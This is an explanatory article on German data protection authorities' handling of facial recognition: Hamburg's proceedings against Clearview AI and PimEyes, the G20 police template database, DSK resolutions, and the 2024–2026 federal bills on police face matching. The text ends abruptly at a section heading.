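# German data protection authorities on facial recognition and Clearview AI

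## Face databases, German regulators and the consent rule

Facial recognition software identifies people by turning their faces into numbers and comparing the numbers. In Germany, independent data protection authorities supervise its use, with at least one in each of the sixteen federal states and a commissioner at federal level. Individual authorities have opened proceedings against companies and police forces. Most of the well-known cases come from Hamburg, where the Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI, or the Hamburg authority) has acted against Facebook, the US company Clearview AI and the city's own police. The authorities also state common positions in non-binding resolutions, which they adopt at their national conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK).

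Much of this work concerns whether anyone may compute and keep a numerical description of a person's face without that person's consent. Since 2011, six years before Clearview existed, Hamburg's data protection authority has told companies that they may not.

### How a face search engine works

A face search engine takes a photo of a person and returns other photos of that person from the internet, with their sources. Two regulators that investigated Clearview have described in detail how this works: the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), and the French data protection authority, CNIL, in *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022).

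To collect images for a face database, a program called a crawler goes through public web pages and copies every image in which it detects a face, along with the page's title, address and description. This is called untargeted scraping because the crawler isn't looking for particular people. According to CNIL, Clearview's crawler took pictures of children as well as adults from social networks, company staff pages, blogs and online videos, and left out only a few hundred addresses belonging to large "adult" sites. Clearview told the Canadian investigators that it respected privacy settings and robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator can tell crawlers to stay away. Neither protects someone whose picture a friend, a club or a newspaper has put on an open page.

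Next, a neural network converts each face into a template, a set of numbers that software can compare with the numbers for other faces. Clearview's templates have 512 numbers each. The Hamburg and French regulators both call the result a "hash", which is a little misleading. Templates are useful because two different photos of the same face yield similar numbers, whereas an ordinary hash function gives very different outputs for two nearly identical files.

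The customer then uploads a picture, such as a frame from a surveillance camera. The same network computes a template for it, and the software compares that template with all the others in the database. It shows the customer the closest matches as a list of thumbnails, each with a link to the page it came from. Because the software looks for similar templates, a search can also return a stranger who looks like the person in the picture.

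Clearview does not need to know anyone's name, because the pages it links to can reveal who a person is. The company told Canadian regulators that it held no names, addresses, birth dates or locations for the people in its database, although CNIL found that results could include location data embedded in the photo files. *Clearview AI and the GDPR* (Marx and Dahi, 2020), a set of slides for a privacy workshop, illustrates what links can reveal with three invented web addresses: a company's staff page reveals a name and an employer, a social network profile a political opinion, and a dating profile a sexual orientation. Matthias Marx, one of the two speakers, filed the complaint that led to the Hamburg case against Clearview.

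### Clearview AI

Clearview was founded in 2017 and sells access to its search engine from the United States. Its database held 3 billion images in March 2020 (Fortune, 2020), and the Canadian regulators still gave "over three billion" in February 2021. It has grown more than twentyfold since. CNIL put it at over 20 billion in October 2022. *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, gave over 30 billion in May 2023. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) cites a company figure of more than 60 billion, and the 2026 company profile on the trade news site Biometric Update gives "70+ billion". These figures count images, not people, and the recent ones are Clearview's own.

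Clearview's clientele has narrowed. The company told the Canadian regulators that its tool was for law enforcement only, but conceded that its terms had earlier covered "security professionals" too, and various private organisations had used free trials. Fortune's 2020 list of clients included US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Department of Justice, but also Walmart and the National Basketball Association. In October 2025, Britain's Upper Tribunal described the customers as public and private bodies working in national security or criminal law enforcement (*The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, 2025).

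Clearview is a small business for the size of its database. Early in 2025 its annual recurring revenue was $16 million and it had yet to make a profit, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. That September, ICE's investigations arm signed a $9.2 million contract with the company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A year later Clearview was testing a prototype called InquiryIQ, which starts from a face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses and associates. The company had not released it to police, according to Gulf News's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

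### Who supervises whom

German data protection supervision follows the federal structure. Each state has its own authority, and Bavaria has two, one for public bodies and one for companies. A state authority oversees the companies based in its state and the state's own administration, including the police. The federal commissioner oversees federal bodies such as the Federal Criminal Police Office. Hamburg is a small state, but its authority, the HmbBfDI, supervises some very large companies. The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2020* (2021), notes that it is responsible for Google throughout Germany.

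Germany's eighteen data protection authorities can each interpret the same law differently, and they use the DSK to try to agree. The DSK cannot give instructions to its members or to companies. Johannes Caspar, who led the Hamburg authority until June 2021, acknowledged in the annual report that splitting responsibilities in a federal system carries particular dangers, but he argued against moving supervision to the federal level.

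Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company with offices in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. That authority must seek consensus with the others concerned, and if they cannot agree, the EDPB decides by majority. Caspar thought the arrangement was failing. By the end of 2020, the EDPB had settled only one dispute this way, and the global technology companies had gone almost unpunished.

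Companies without an EU establishment fall outside the lead-authority system. CNIL explained that each national authority is competent to act against them on its own territory, so the French, Austrian and Hamburg authorities could each run a case against Clearview. The GDPR applies to such companies if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or if their processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour there.

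### What an authority can order

Article 58 of the GDPR allows every data protection authority to demand information, issue warnings and reprimands, order a company to delete data, restrict or ban processing, and impose fines. In August 2020, the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) ordered Clearview by formal notice to answer a set of questions, as it announced in *Auskunftsheranziehungsbescheid gegen Clearview AI erlassen* (2020). The Austrian authority ordered Clearview to delete one complainant's data in May 2023.

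Before a German authority issues an order, it normally sends the addressee a consultation letter (*Anhörung*) explaining what it intends to do and inviting a reply. Hamburg sent Clearview such a letter in January 2021, though much of the press reported it as a deletion order.

Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Earlier German law capped them at 150,000 euros for negligent violations and 300,000 euros for intentional ones. Google paid about 150,000 euros after it emerged that its Street View cars had been recording the contents of unencrypted wifi networks.

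For a face search company with no European offices, a deletion order may be a bigger worry than a fine, at least where a court might enforce it. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview nearly 100 million euros in total, by Reuters' count, and the Austrian privacy organisation noyb says that the company ignores these fines. But in its dispute with the British regulator, Clearview has argued that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

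### Why the template is more sensitive than the photo

A photo of a recognisable person is already personal data, and anyone who processes it needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. One flexible basis allows a company to rely on its "legitimate interests" unless the interests of the person in the picture outweigh them.

The template gets stricter treatment than the source image. CNIL regards it as separate data, and it fits the GDPR's definition of biometric data in Article 4(14), which covers personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm unique identification. The 512 numbers that Clearview computes from a holiday photo on a website result from such processing, but the photo itself does not.

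Under Article 9(1), nobody may process biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. Health data, political opinions and religious beliefs fall under the same ban. Explicit consent is the most important exception in practice. Others cover data that the person has "manifestly made public", life-threatening emergencies in which the person cannot consent, legal claims, and processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. Further exceptions cover employment law, health care and research. Legitimate interests are not on the list, so a company cannot justify a template database by arguing that the usefulness of its service outweighs the intrusion.

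In its consultation letter to Clearview, HmbBfDI (2021) classed the hash value as biometric data, applied the general ban on processing such data, and found that no exception fitted, noting in particular that the complainant had not consented.

The exception for data that people have made public themselves is the obvious one for a face search company to rely on. Clearview made a similar argument in Canada, saying that it needed no consent for publicly available images and that searching for someone's face did no more harm than searching for their name on Google. The Canadian regulators rejected this under their own statutes, on the grounds that people whose pictures are online have no reason to expect a company to use those pictures to identify them. The argument looks even weaker under the GDPR. Other people upload many of the pictures, and even someone who posts a selfie has published only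 the photo, not the template the company makes from it.

Regulators can act against a face database without relying on Article 9. In November 2021, the French authority ordered Clearview to comply with Article 6 and the rules on access and erasure, while the Austrian authority cited both Articles 6 and 9.

The GDPR does not apply when public authorities prevent or prosecute crime. A 2016 EU directive covers that work instead, through federal and state laws, so the German dispute over police face recognition has centred on whether those laws contain a specific enough permission. But a private company is not exempt from the GDPR just because it sells to the police. Clearview argued in Britain that the regulation did not cover its processing because its foreign clients were carrying out state functions, and the Upper Tribunal disagreed.

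### Facebook's photo tags and the 2014 resolution

The consent rule is older than the GDPR. In 2011 the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) opened administrative proceedings against Facebook over a function that helped users find and tag people in photos. The function needed a database in which Facebook had biometrically processed pictures of as many users as possible and assigned each user an individual face ID, though HmbBfDI later conceded that the function looked harmless. Facebook had introduced it in Europe without asking those users, who could opt out only if they found the setting. The authority held that an opt-out does not replace consent and that the function was unlawful.

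The authority would not accept an opt-out for face templates, but it had negotiated one with Google for Street View. Residents of the twenty largest German cities could have their homes blurred before the service started.

According to the Hamburg authority, Facebook then stopped the function in Europe and brought it back only once the GDPR applied, this time on the basis of consent. The authority's account does not show how far its proceedings, rather than pressure from elsewhere, led to these changes.

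In March 2014 the federal and state commissioners met in Hamburg and adopted this position jointly. *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung durch Internetdienste* (2014), a resolution of the Konferenz der Datenschutzbeauftragten des Bundes und der Länder (as the DSK was then called), focuses on social networks but describes dangers that go beyond them. It warns that someone could use stored templates to filter pictures of a target person out of the mass of photos on the internet, which is close to what Clearview later sold. It also warns that someone could compare live video with the templates to identify demonstrators and passers-by.

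Above all, the regulators demanded that an internet service create a permanent face template only with the valid consent of the person concerned. Users had to consent actively and explicitly, after the service had clearly explained how it would make and use the templates, for what purposes and with what risks. A clause in the terms of use or the privacy policy was not enough. The service also could not use the templates for a purpose other than the one users had consented to.

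The commissioners allowed one exception because software looking for a consenting user in a new group photo has to measure every face, including those of people who never consented. The resolution therefore permitted a template without consent for a "logical second", just long enough to compare it with templates already lawfully stored, and only for the purpose covered by the original consent. The service had to tell people about the comparison and delete the unconsented templates immediately afterwards. It could not store templates of third parties, since people who do not use a service generally cannot consent to it. A database like Clearview's is built largely from the faces of such third parties.

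German law at the time did not list biometric data among the specially protected categories, but the commissioners applied the stricter consent standard for those categories anyway. Four years later, Article 9 made biometric identification data one of them. The law also became stricter than the resolution in one respect. The "logical second" rested on provisions of the old Federal Data Protection Act that weighed a company's interests against the person's. Article 9(2) has no such general balancing test, so even a template that exists for a moment now arguably needs its own exception.

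## The Hamburg proceedings against Clearview AI and PimEyes

Both of Hamburg's cases against face search engines began with complaints from Matthias Marx, a member of the hacker association Chaos Computer Club (CCC). The Clearview case ran for almost three years and ended without an order. The PimEyes case took more than five years and ended with a letter to the company, and Marx has sued the authority over it.

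### Marx's complaint and the seventeen questions

In January 2020, two days after the New York Times revealed that Clearview existed, Marx asked the company what data it held on him and enclosed a photo of his face for the search. EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021), a chronology that the CCC and noyb wrote for the network of digital rights groups, reports that Clearview asked for a government ID. Marx ignored the request, but in February the company sent him results with two photos of him and said it had deleted the photo he had supplied. In May it wrote again, unprompted, with new results that included eight pictures of other people, so it had apparently kept the search photo.

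On 18 February 2020 Marx complained to the Hamburg authority that Clearview was processing his biometric data without consent. The authority first rejected the complaint, saying the GDPR did not apply, and opened an investigation only after further submissions. The GDPR's application was uncertain because Clearview had no European office and its searches might not have counted as monitoring people in the EU. Much of the later dispute was about whether they did.

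The authority sent Clearview questions on 19 March. It asked where the company got its data, what it used it for, and whether people who request their data also learn which customers have searched for them. According to HmbBfDI's annual report for 2020, Clearview replied on time but described its processing only vaguely and otherwise insisted that the GDPR did not apply. The authority wrote again on 26 May and received another evasive answer.

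On 14 August the authority issued a binding demand with 17 sets of questions. It gave Clearview until mid-September to answer and threatened a penalty of €10,000 for each set left unanswered, up to €170,000 in total. In a statement HmbBfDI published four days later, Caspar said he expected the company either to answer or to challenge the demand, which would have let a court decide the matter. Clearview answered in September.

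*Clearview AI Inc*, an entry in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker database of data protection fines, lists a €10,000 fine from Hamburg in 2020 for failing to provide information. This looks like a mistake because the sum matches the penalty threatened for a single set of questions, and such a penalty (*Zwangsgeld*) is meant to force compliance, not to punish a violation. In its annual report, HmbBfDI mentions only the threat and adds that Clearview had by then answered sufficiently.

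### The consultation letter of January 2021

On 27 January 2021 the authority sent Clearview a consultation letter. It considered the requirements for a deletion order to be met and asked the company to delete Marx's template and confirm the deletion by 12 February.

Most of the legal reasoning concerns whether the GDPR applies at all, and the authority's argument had shifted over the previous months. In August 2020, HmbBfDI had relied partly on Clearview's use of cookies to track people who used its app, some of whom might be in the EU. This was an indirect way to protect Marx, who had never used the app. The annual report focuses instead on the people in the pictures. Clearview's customers can see in which private and professional settings someone appears, and Article 3(2)(b) requires only that the processing be "related to" monitoring. On this view, the GDPR also covers a company that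 makes monitoring possible for its customers.

In the consultation letter, HmbBfDI went further and treated Clearview itself as monitoring people. It used a legal commentary's definition, under which behaviour is monitored when someone records it in a targeted manner and stores it as personal data. The recording need not be systematic, and neither the motive nor the sensitivity of the behaviour matters. Later use of the data for profiling is a decisive indicator. Clearview fits this definition because it stores social network accounts, forum posts and blog pages linked to a face and can produce a profile from them at any time.

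Clearview argued that monitoring means observing someone over a period, whereas it supplied only a "snapshot of some photos available on the internet". In response, the authority pointed to the results Marx had received in May 2020. One entry, from a stock photo page, read "an archive photo dated 28 November 2012 shows students", and another looked like an updated version of it. The authority concluded that Clearview was archiving sources over time and, because the caption presented Marx as a student, was also processing information about his behaviour, which Clearview had denied.

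I would not put much weight on the stock photo.

Clearview did not exist until 2017, so the 2012 date must come from the page it copied, and a single crawl could have collected both entries. But the authority did not need this evidence. If monitoring does not require observation over a period, the snapshot defence fails even if it is accurate. As EDRi's guest authors noted, the point about profiling means that a company cannot escape the GDPR by leaving the identification of people to its customers.

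The Hamburg authority considered the template unlawful because the GDPR applied and no exception to its ban on biometric processing was available. Article 17(1)(d) requires the deletion of unlawfully processed data, and Article 58(2)(g) allows an authority to order it, in the Hamburg authority's view even without a separate request from the person concerned.

In its annual report, HmbBfDI accepted that someone who deliberately sets a profile picture to public may have "manifestly made public" that photo, so the exception in Article 9(2)(e) might cover it. But Clearview then processes the photo biometrically to build its database, and the authority required consent for this second step.

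### What the letter left out

Marx had asked to have both his photos and his template deleted, but the authority asked Clearview to delete only the template. The authority found only the template unlawful, under the strict rules of Article 9. It did not examine whether Clearview had a legal basis under Article 6 for keeping the photos.

This would have limited the protection even if Clearview had complied. The company would still have had the photos and could have computed the template again, and its crawler could have found more pictures of Marx on the open web. Clearview would have needed to keep a template of his face to recognise and skip those pictures.

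The planned order also covered only Marx, although hardly anyone else in the database had consented either. noyb's *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021) criticises this limit. noyb had argued for a ban on collecting photos of any European resident. In its view, every data protection authority may go beyond the individual complaint, and without a general order each European would have to complain separately about something that was illegal from the start.

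Later decisions elsewhere partly support this argument. The Italian, Greek and French authorities told Clearview to stop processing the data of people in their countries, not just the data of individual complainants. But none of them imposed an EU-wide ban, and Hamburg's territory is a single German state.

Clearview has said publicly that it has no offices or customers in the EU and cannot tell from a photo whether the person in it lives there. The GDPR can still apply, because it covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The difficulty of identifying EU residents is a real practical problem, but it hardly helps Clearview. If the company cannot identify them, it can obey a territorial ban only by ending indiscriminate collection, which is more or less what noyb wanted.

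### Closure without an order

The confusion in the press about a deletion order can be traced to noyb and EDRi. The headline of noyb's report used the word "ordered", although the text said that the authority had "preliminarily" found the profiles illegal and was consulting Clearview before an "intended order". Two weeks later, an article for EDRi referred to a decision and an ordered deletion. The letter sets a deadline and sounds firm, but it did not yet oblige Clearview to delete anything.

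The authority never issued the order. noyb's published case log shows nearly two years of status requests and calls after the letter. In February 2022 noyb asked for a decision by a set date, then agreed to wait for further evidence. On 4 November 2022 the authority said by telephone that it had closed the individual case and would continue with a procedure on its own initiative. noyb had received no formal decision and asked for one. The last entry, on 20 December 2022, reads: "No more supervisory measures."

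The log contains no reason for the closure, no result of the own-initiative procedure, and no record of whether Clearview deleted Marx's template. noyb's *HmbBfDI (Hamburg)*, an overview of its complaints there, lists the case under "Other Outcome".

HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2021* (2022) has no chapter or index entry on Clearview, although the consultation letter dates from 2021. It does describe an office under strain. Caspar left in the spring, his deputy Ulrich Kühn ran the authority for almost six months, and Thomas Fuchs took over in November. Written submissions passed 4,000 for the first time, and Fuchs conceded that the authority could not answer people within a reasonable time. This may help explain the delay, but not why the authority dropped an order after it had already written the reasons for it.

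### What other countries achieved

Other European authorities did reach formal decisions. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the following year because the company had not complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. The Austrian authority came closest to what Hamburg had planned, ordering Clearview to delete a single complainant's data without imposing a fine.

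There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech news site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová calls the Clearview case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR, and one that is not going well.

So a Hamburg order might not have got Marx's template deleted either. It would still have been useful, because Clearview could have challenged it and a German court might then have ruled on whether the GDPR applies to the company, as Caspar had hoped in 2020. Instead, the Hamburg authority sent a consultation letter and then closed the file, which left the courts nothing to review on that question.

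### PimEyes: five years and an information letter

PimEyes offers a similar search to the general public. Users in Germany pay €32.90 a month to search for up to 75 faces a day, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026). Because the company sells its service to people in the EU, it is easier to show that the GDPR applies to PimEyes than to Clearview. The difficulty has been finding out where PimEyes is based.

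Marx complained about PimEyes on 31 July 2020. HmbBfDI reported that by the end of that year the company, originally Polish, had registered in the Seychelles as Face Recognition Solutions Ltd., and that the Polish authority was checking whether it was still responsible for the company. The Polish authority would be responsible if PimEyes still had its main establishment in Poland, and Hamburg would be if the company had no main establishment in the EU.

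The question of jurisdiction over PimEyes stayed open for years. According to the case log kept by noyb, which joined the proceedings in May 2021, the Hamburg authority argued in August 2022 that Poland was not competent because PimEyes had no establishment there. It also argued that it could not enforce a decision itself. noyb asked for a decision anyway. That November the authority asked for more information showing that PimEyes had an establishment in the EU, and in October 2023 noyb sent it material from the Polish company register.

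The authority closed the case in November 2025, according to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*, a statement by kantorkel (2026) for the CCC. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority assumed that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have responded to Marx's requests for access and deletion. Yet it sent the company only an "information letter" and held that it did not have to do more, because PimEyes was based in Dubai and did not respond to enquiries. Over the years the company had also given addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and noyb says the authority apparently never checked whether any of them was accurate.

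This is hard to reconcile with the authority's earlier position. In its report for 2020, HmbBfDI wrote of Clearview and PimEyes that it could take measures against a company with no seat in Europe, and that doubts about jurisdiction must not create a legal vacuum. Five years later, it stopped the proceedings because the company was not in Europe.

HmbBfDI rarely issues formal orders. Its *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026) records more than 4,200 complaints, 22 reprimands, 19 fines and only two instructions or orders for the year the PimEyes case closed. The report's table of contents and index do not mention PimEyes.

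### The lawsuit against the authority

On 30 April 2026, Marx went to court. Some reports, including MLex's *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of action against PimEyes* (2026), name noyb as the claimant, but kantorkel says it is Marx. Both noyb and the CCC support him.

He wants the authority to take effective action, and noyb suggests freezing PimEyes' funds in Europe, requiring its service providers to delete data, or acting directly against its Georgian managing director. The second option seems the most promising, since the GDPR also gives authorities powers over companies that process data on someone else's behalf, and a hosting company in the EU cannot ignore an order as easily as a firm in Dubai. But it depends on PimEyes using such companies, and noyb names none. Similarly, the funds would have to be located before they could be frozen.

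The legal dispute is about how much discretion an authority has once it considers a practice unlawful. Hamburg can cite a September 2024 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, in a case from Hesse, which held that an authority need not use its corrective powers after a breach if doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate. But that case involved a savings bank that had already dealt with an employee's unauthorised access to a customer's data. PimEyes has not remedied anything, and its business depends on its database.

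The authority's better argument is that an order nobody can enforce wastes scarce staff time. noyb replies that the authority is only speculating, since it has not tried any measure and some risk of failure always remains. The fines against Clearview give both sides some support, because authorities can evidently take formal decisions against an absent company, but such decisions may achieve little.

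If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint, and noyb expects it would then probably have to take measures that provide effective relief. In October 2026, Köver found that PimEyes was still online, although the EU's AI Act had by then banned building face databases through untargeted scraping.

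## Police facial recognition: the G20 case and the DSK resolutions

The GDPR does not cover police work, so the dispute over police facial recognition is about whether any statute permits face templates. Germany's data protection authorities said in 2017 and again in 2024 that none did, and the Hamburg authority tried to enforce this view against the city's police.

### The Videmo database

After the riots during the G20 summit in Hamburg in the summer of 2017, the police collected footage from their own cameras, public transport, the media and private citizens who had uploaded recordings. By August 2018 they had about 32,000 video and image files, according to HmbBfDI's annual report for 2020. The collection started at 17 terabytes and kept growing.

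The police searched the footage with a facial recognition program called Videmo 360. The program converted all the faces in the footage into templates, so officers could look for a suspect in every file at once instead of watching the recordings. Most of the people in this template database had nothing to do with the riots.

The Hamburg authority objected to the biometric measurement of thousands of bystanders and saw no sufficient legal basis for it. On 18 December 2018 it ordered the deletion of the template database. The order did not cover the footage, which officers could have kept viewing as usual.

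Hamburg's interior ministry, which oversees the police, sued, and on 23 October 2019 the Hamburg Administrative Court set the order aside. According to HmbBfDI, the data protection authority that lost the case, the court held that the authority may not check whether any legal basis exists when public bodies process data in their official role. On this account, the authority and the court were partly addressing different questions. The authority said that the police had no permission to measure all these faces, while the court was concerned with the limits of the authority's powers.

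The court's position would leave a large gap in supervision. Few of the people in the footage could have known that the police had a template of their face, so they were unlikely to go to court. If the data protection authority cannot question the legal basis, a judge may never review it.

### How the case ended

The Administrative Court had ruled out an appeal, so the authority had to ask the Higher Administrative Court for permission to bring one. Meanwhile, the police unexpectedly did what the order had demanded and destroyed the hard drives containing the templates. They said the investigations were over and they no longer needed the database. They also argued that the higher court should now refuse permission, which would have made their victory final.

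On 15 December 2022 the higher court granted leave to appeal anyway. According to HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2022* (2023), the judges found that the authority still had a legitimate interest in having the judgment against it overturned. They also considered it unsettled how far the authority may review the legal basis of police data processing, and thought the answer would depend on EU law.

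They never gave that answer. Because the templates no longer existed, both sides declared the dispute over, and the court discontinued the proceedings on 17 May 2023. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024) notes that the 2019 judgment no longer has any effect.

The court ordered the interior ministry to pay the costs because the ministry would probably have lost on procedural grounds. The ministry had asked the court to declare that the deletion order had been unlawful from the start. The court considered that request inadmissible because the order concerned a single case and the judges saw no risk of repetition. They did not decide whether the police had been allowed to build the database.

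The HmbBfDI predicted that many of the same questions would come up the next time police used such software. Within a year it became known that police in Saxony were already using a similar system.

### The resolutions of 2017 and 2024

A few months before the G20 summit, several pilot projects were testing video surveillance that could recognise faces or unusual behaviour. In *Einsatz von Videokameras zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung birgt erhebliche Risiken* (2017), adopted on 30 March, the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) warned that such cameras could destroy people's freedom to move about in public anonymously. Police could follow where a person goes and whom they meet, and link this to whatever else they know about them.

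The DSK argued that existing laws on video surveillance allowed the police to take and record pictures, but not to process them further. It said the police could not stretch these laws to cover facial recognition, which intrudes much more deeply. The DSK pointed to the Federal Constitutional Court's case law on number plates, reasoning that if police need a clear and proportionate law to compare number plates with a list of wanted vehicles, they certainly need one to compare faces. It concluded that even a pilot was unlawful.

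It did not ask for a permanent ban, though. A future law would have to regulate whose templates the police may use, what justifies comparing them with the faces on camera, and how the state approves the technical systems.

The Saxon system prompted the Datenschutzkonferenz's next resolution, *Vorsicht bei dem Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungssystemen durch Sicherheitsbehörden* (2024), dated 20 September. One Saxon police directorate owned the system, but investigators had used it for cases in several federal states. To record people on public roads, they relied on sections 100h and 163f of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which deal with technical surveillance and longer-term observation. For the face comparison, they relied on section 98a, which allows computerised searches of data for people who match certain criteria.

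The DSK called these provisions unspecific and held that the Code offers no basis for facial recognition in public spaces, but it did not address each provision separately. The 2017 argument rules out sections 100h and 163f fairly easily, because permission to film someone does not include permission to compute a facial template. Section 98a is harder to rule out because it does allow automated matching. The objection would have to be that a general power to compare data does not cover measuring the faces of everyone who passes a camera.

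According to the DSK, the severity of the intrusion depends on the kind of data, the technology and the degree of automation. The intrusion is more serious when the system captures many people who have given no cause for suspicion, and when the police work covertly. Mistakes can also have grave consequences, including the detention of innocent people.

A lawful statute would therefore have to be specific and proportionate. It would have to state how strong the grounds for using the system must be and which legal interests are important enough to justify its use, set stricter conditions for deeper intrusions, and include additional safeguards. Even then, the DSK would accept such a law only if the EU's AI Act and the constitution allow it and the legislature considers facial recognition strictly necessary.

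Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) go further. In *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, they call for a general ban on biometric mass recognition by public bodies and private companies. This raises a difficulty for the DSK. A narrow law can limit when and where the police switch on a live system, but a running system has to measure every passer-by to find one suspect. A higher legal threshold for using the system will not satisfy anyone who finds this unacceptable in itself. The DSK's position makes sense only if some aims, such as preventing an imminent attack, can justify briefly measuring many uninvolved people.

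### The resolution of 2026

By September 2026, federal and state governments were writing the laws that the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) had found missing, but the DSK thought these laws went much too far. Its *Freiheit schützen* (2026), adopted on 23 September, lists six federal bills along with laws and plans in numerous states. These would let police and customs compare faces and voices with material from the whole internet. Police and the intelligence services would also be able to identify people remotely in public spaces, and some intelligence services would gain access to cameras run by other public bodies or private operators.

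The DSK's new argument in this resolution is that powers that may look tolerable alone reinforce one another, because the agencies cooperate and exchange data. It cited a 2016 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court required security agencies to limit the total amount of surveillance. The DSK asked the legislators to reconsider their plans and review existing laws. Again it did not demand a total ban, but it gave less guidance than in 2017 or 2024 on what an acceptable facial recognition law would look like.

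### Why most alerts can be wrong

The DSK also argued that even if facial recognition software is wrong in only a few cases per thousand, millions of comparisons will put a large number of innocent people under suspicion.

Suppose cameras at a few railway stations check 1,000,000 faces against a list of wanted people, and the software wrongly reports a match for 0.3% of them, producing 3,000 false alerts. If ten wanted people pass the cameras and the software finds nine, the police receive 3,009 alerts, of which about one in 334 is right. Almost every alert is wrong because so few people in the crowd are wanted, even though the software correctly clears 99.7% of innocent passers-by.

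The result depends heavily on the threshold. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts, but the software misses more of the people police are looking for. Human review can reduce false alerts further if an officer compares the pictures before anyone acts. The table shows how much these measures might help. Its figures are all invented and assume that review removes 95% of false alerts and none of the correct ones.

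| Setting | False alerts | Wanted people found | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% false matches, no review | 3,000 | 9 of 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.3% false matches, with review | 150 | 9 of 10 | 5.7% |
| Higher threshold, 0.01% false matches, no review | 100 | 7 of 10 | 6.5% |
| Higher threshold, with review | 5 | 7 of 10 | 58% |

A well-adjusted system with careful reviewers could produce alerts worth following up, so the DSK's argument does not prove that facial recognition is useless. But the last row is optimistic, because the false alerts that remain at a high threshold involve the people who look most like the suspect, whom a human reviewer is also most likely to misidentify.

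A longer list also leads to more mistakes, because a live system compares each passer-by with every wanted person on it. With 300 people on the list, an error rate of one false match in 100,000 comparisons gives each innocent passer-by about a 0.3% chance of being wrongly matched. In an internet search, the police compare one face with a vast number of others. Even at one false match per million comparisons, searching a database of a billion faces would produce about 1,000 false matches.

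The DSK doubts that human review works as intended. Citing a March 2026 decision by the Tübingen Regional Court, it says that where police already use facial recognition, there is a real danger that officers quickly accept a hit as correct and take action against the person. In its view, this blurs the line between human decisions and automated ones, which the law generally prohibits.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a 2023 case about credit scores. As HmbBfDI summarises the ruling, the ban on automated decisions also applies when an algorithm effectively decides and human review is only a formality. The reviewer must understand how the system reached its result and be able to spot and overrule errors. This is a sensible test for the police too, although the case did not concern them. An officer who sees only two similar faces and the word "match" would probably not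 meet it.

### Internet matching, from 2024 to 2026

In internet matching, the police compare the face or voice of a person they are looking for with publicly available material online. The federal government first tried to legalise it in 2024, after several terrorist attacks. Its counter-terrorism bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), would have given the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) a new power to do this. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the bill on 18 October 2024 as the *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, did not give the consent it needed. The governing coalition collapsed before it could try again.

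The next coalition, of the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), returned to the idea in spring 2026 with three bills. The first, the federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), is a general police bill covering the BKA and the Federal Police. The second deals with international terrorism, and the third amends the Code of Criminal Procedure. Of the two police bills, only the terrorism bill needs the Bundesrat's consent, so the Bundesrat could no longer stop the whole police package by refusing it. The migration office would also be able to use facial recognition to identify asylum seekers.

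The government has budgeted for a permanent operation. A Bundestag paper puts the BKA's extra costs for internet matching and automated data analysis at about €7.6 million in 2027, falling to roughly €4 million a year by 2030. The plans also include 56 new posts at the BKA, which cost another €7.6 million a year, and 36 at the Federal Police.

The federal government argues in its terrorism bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026), that police urgently need these tools against serious crime. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig says the changes would only speed up searches that officers may already do by hand, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*.

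Hubig makes the most appealing argument for the bills but understates the difference between a detective looking through a suspect's public photos, which nobody objects to, and software finding a face among billions. The detective looks at a few profiles that seem relevant. The software works only if someone has already computed templates for the other faces, including those of people no detective would have had a reason to look at.

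### The September hearing

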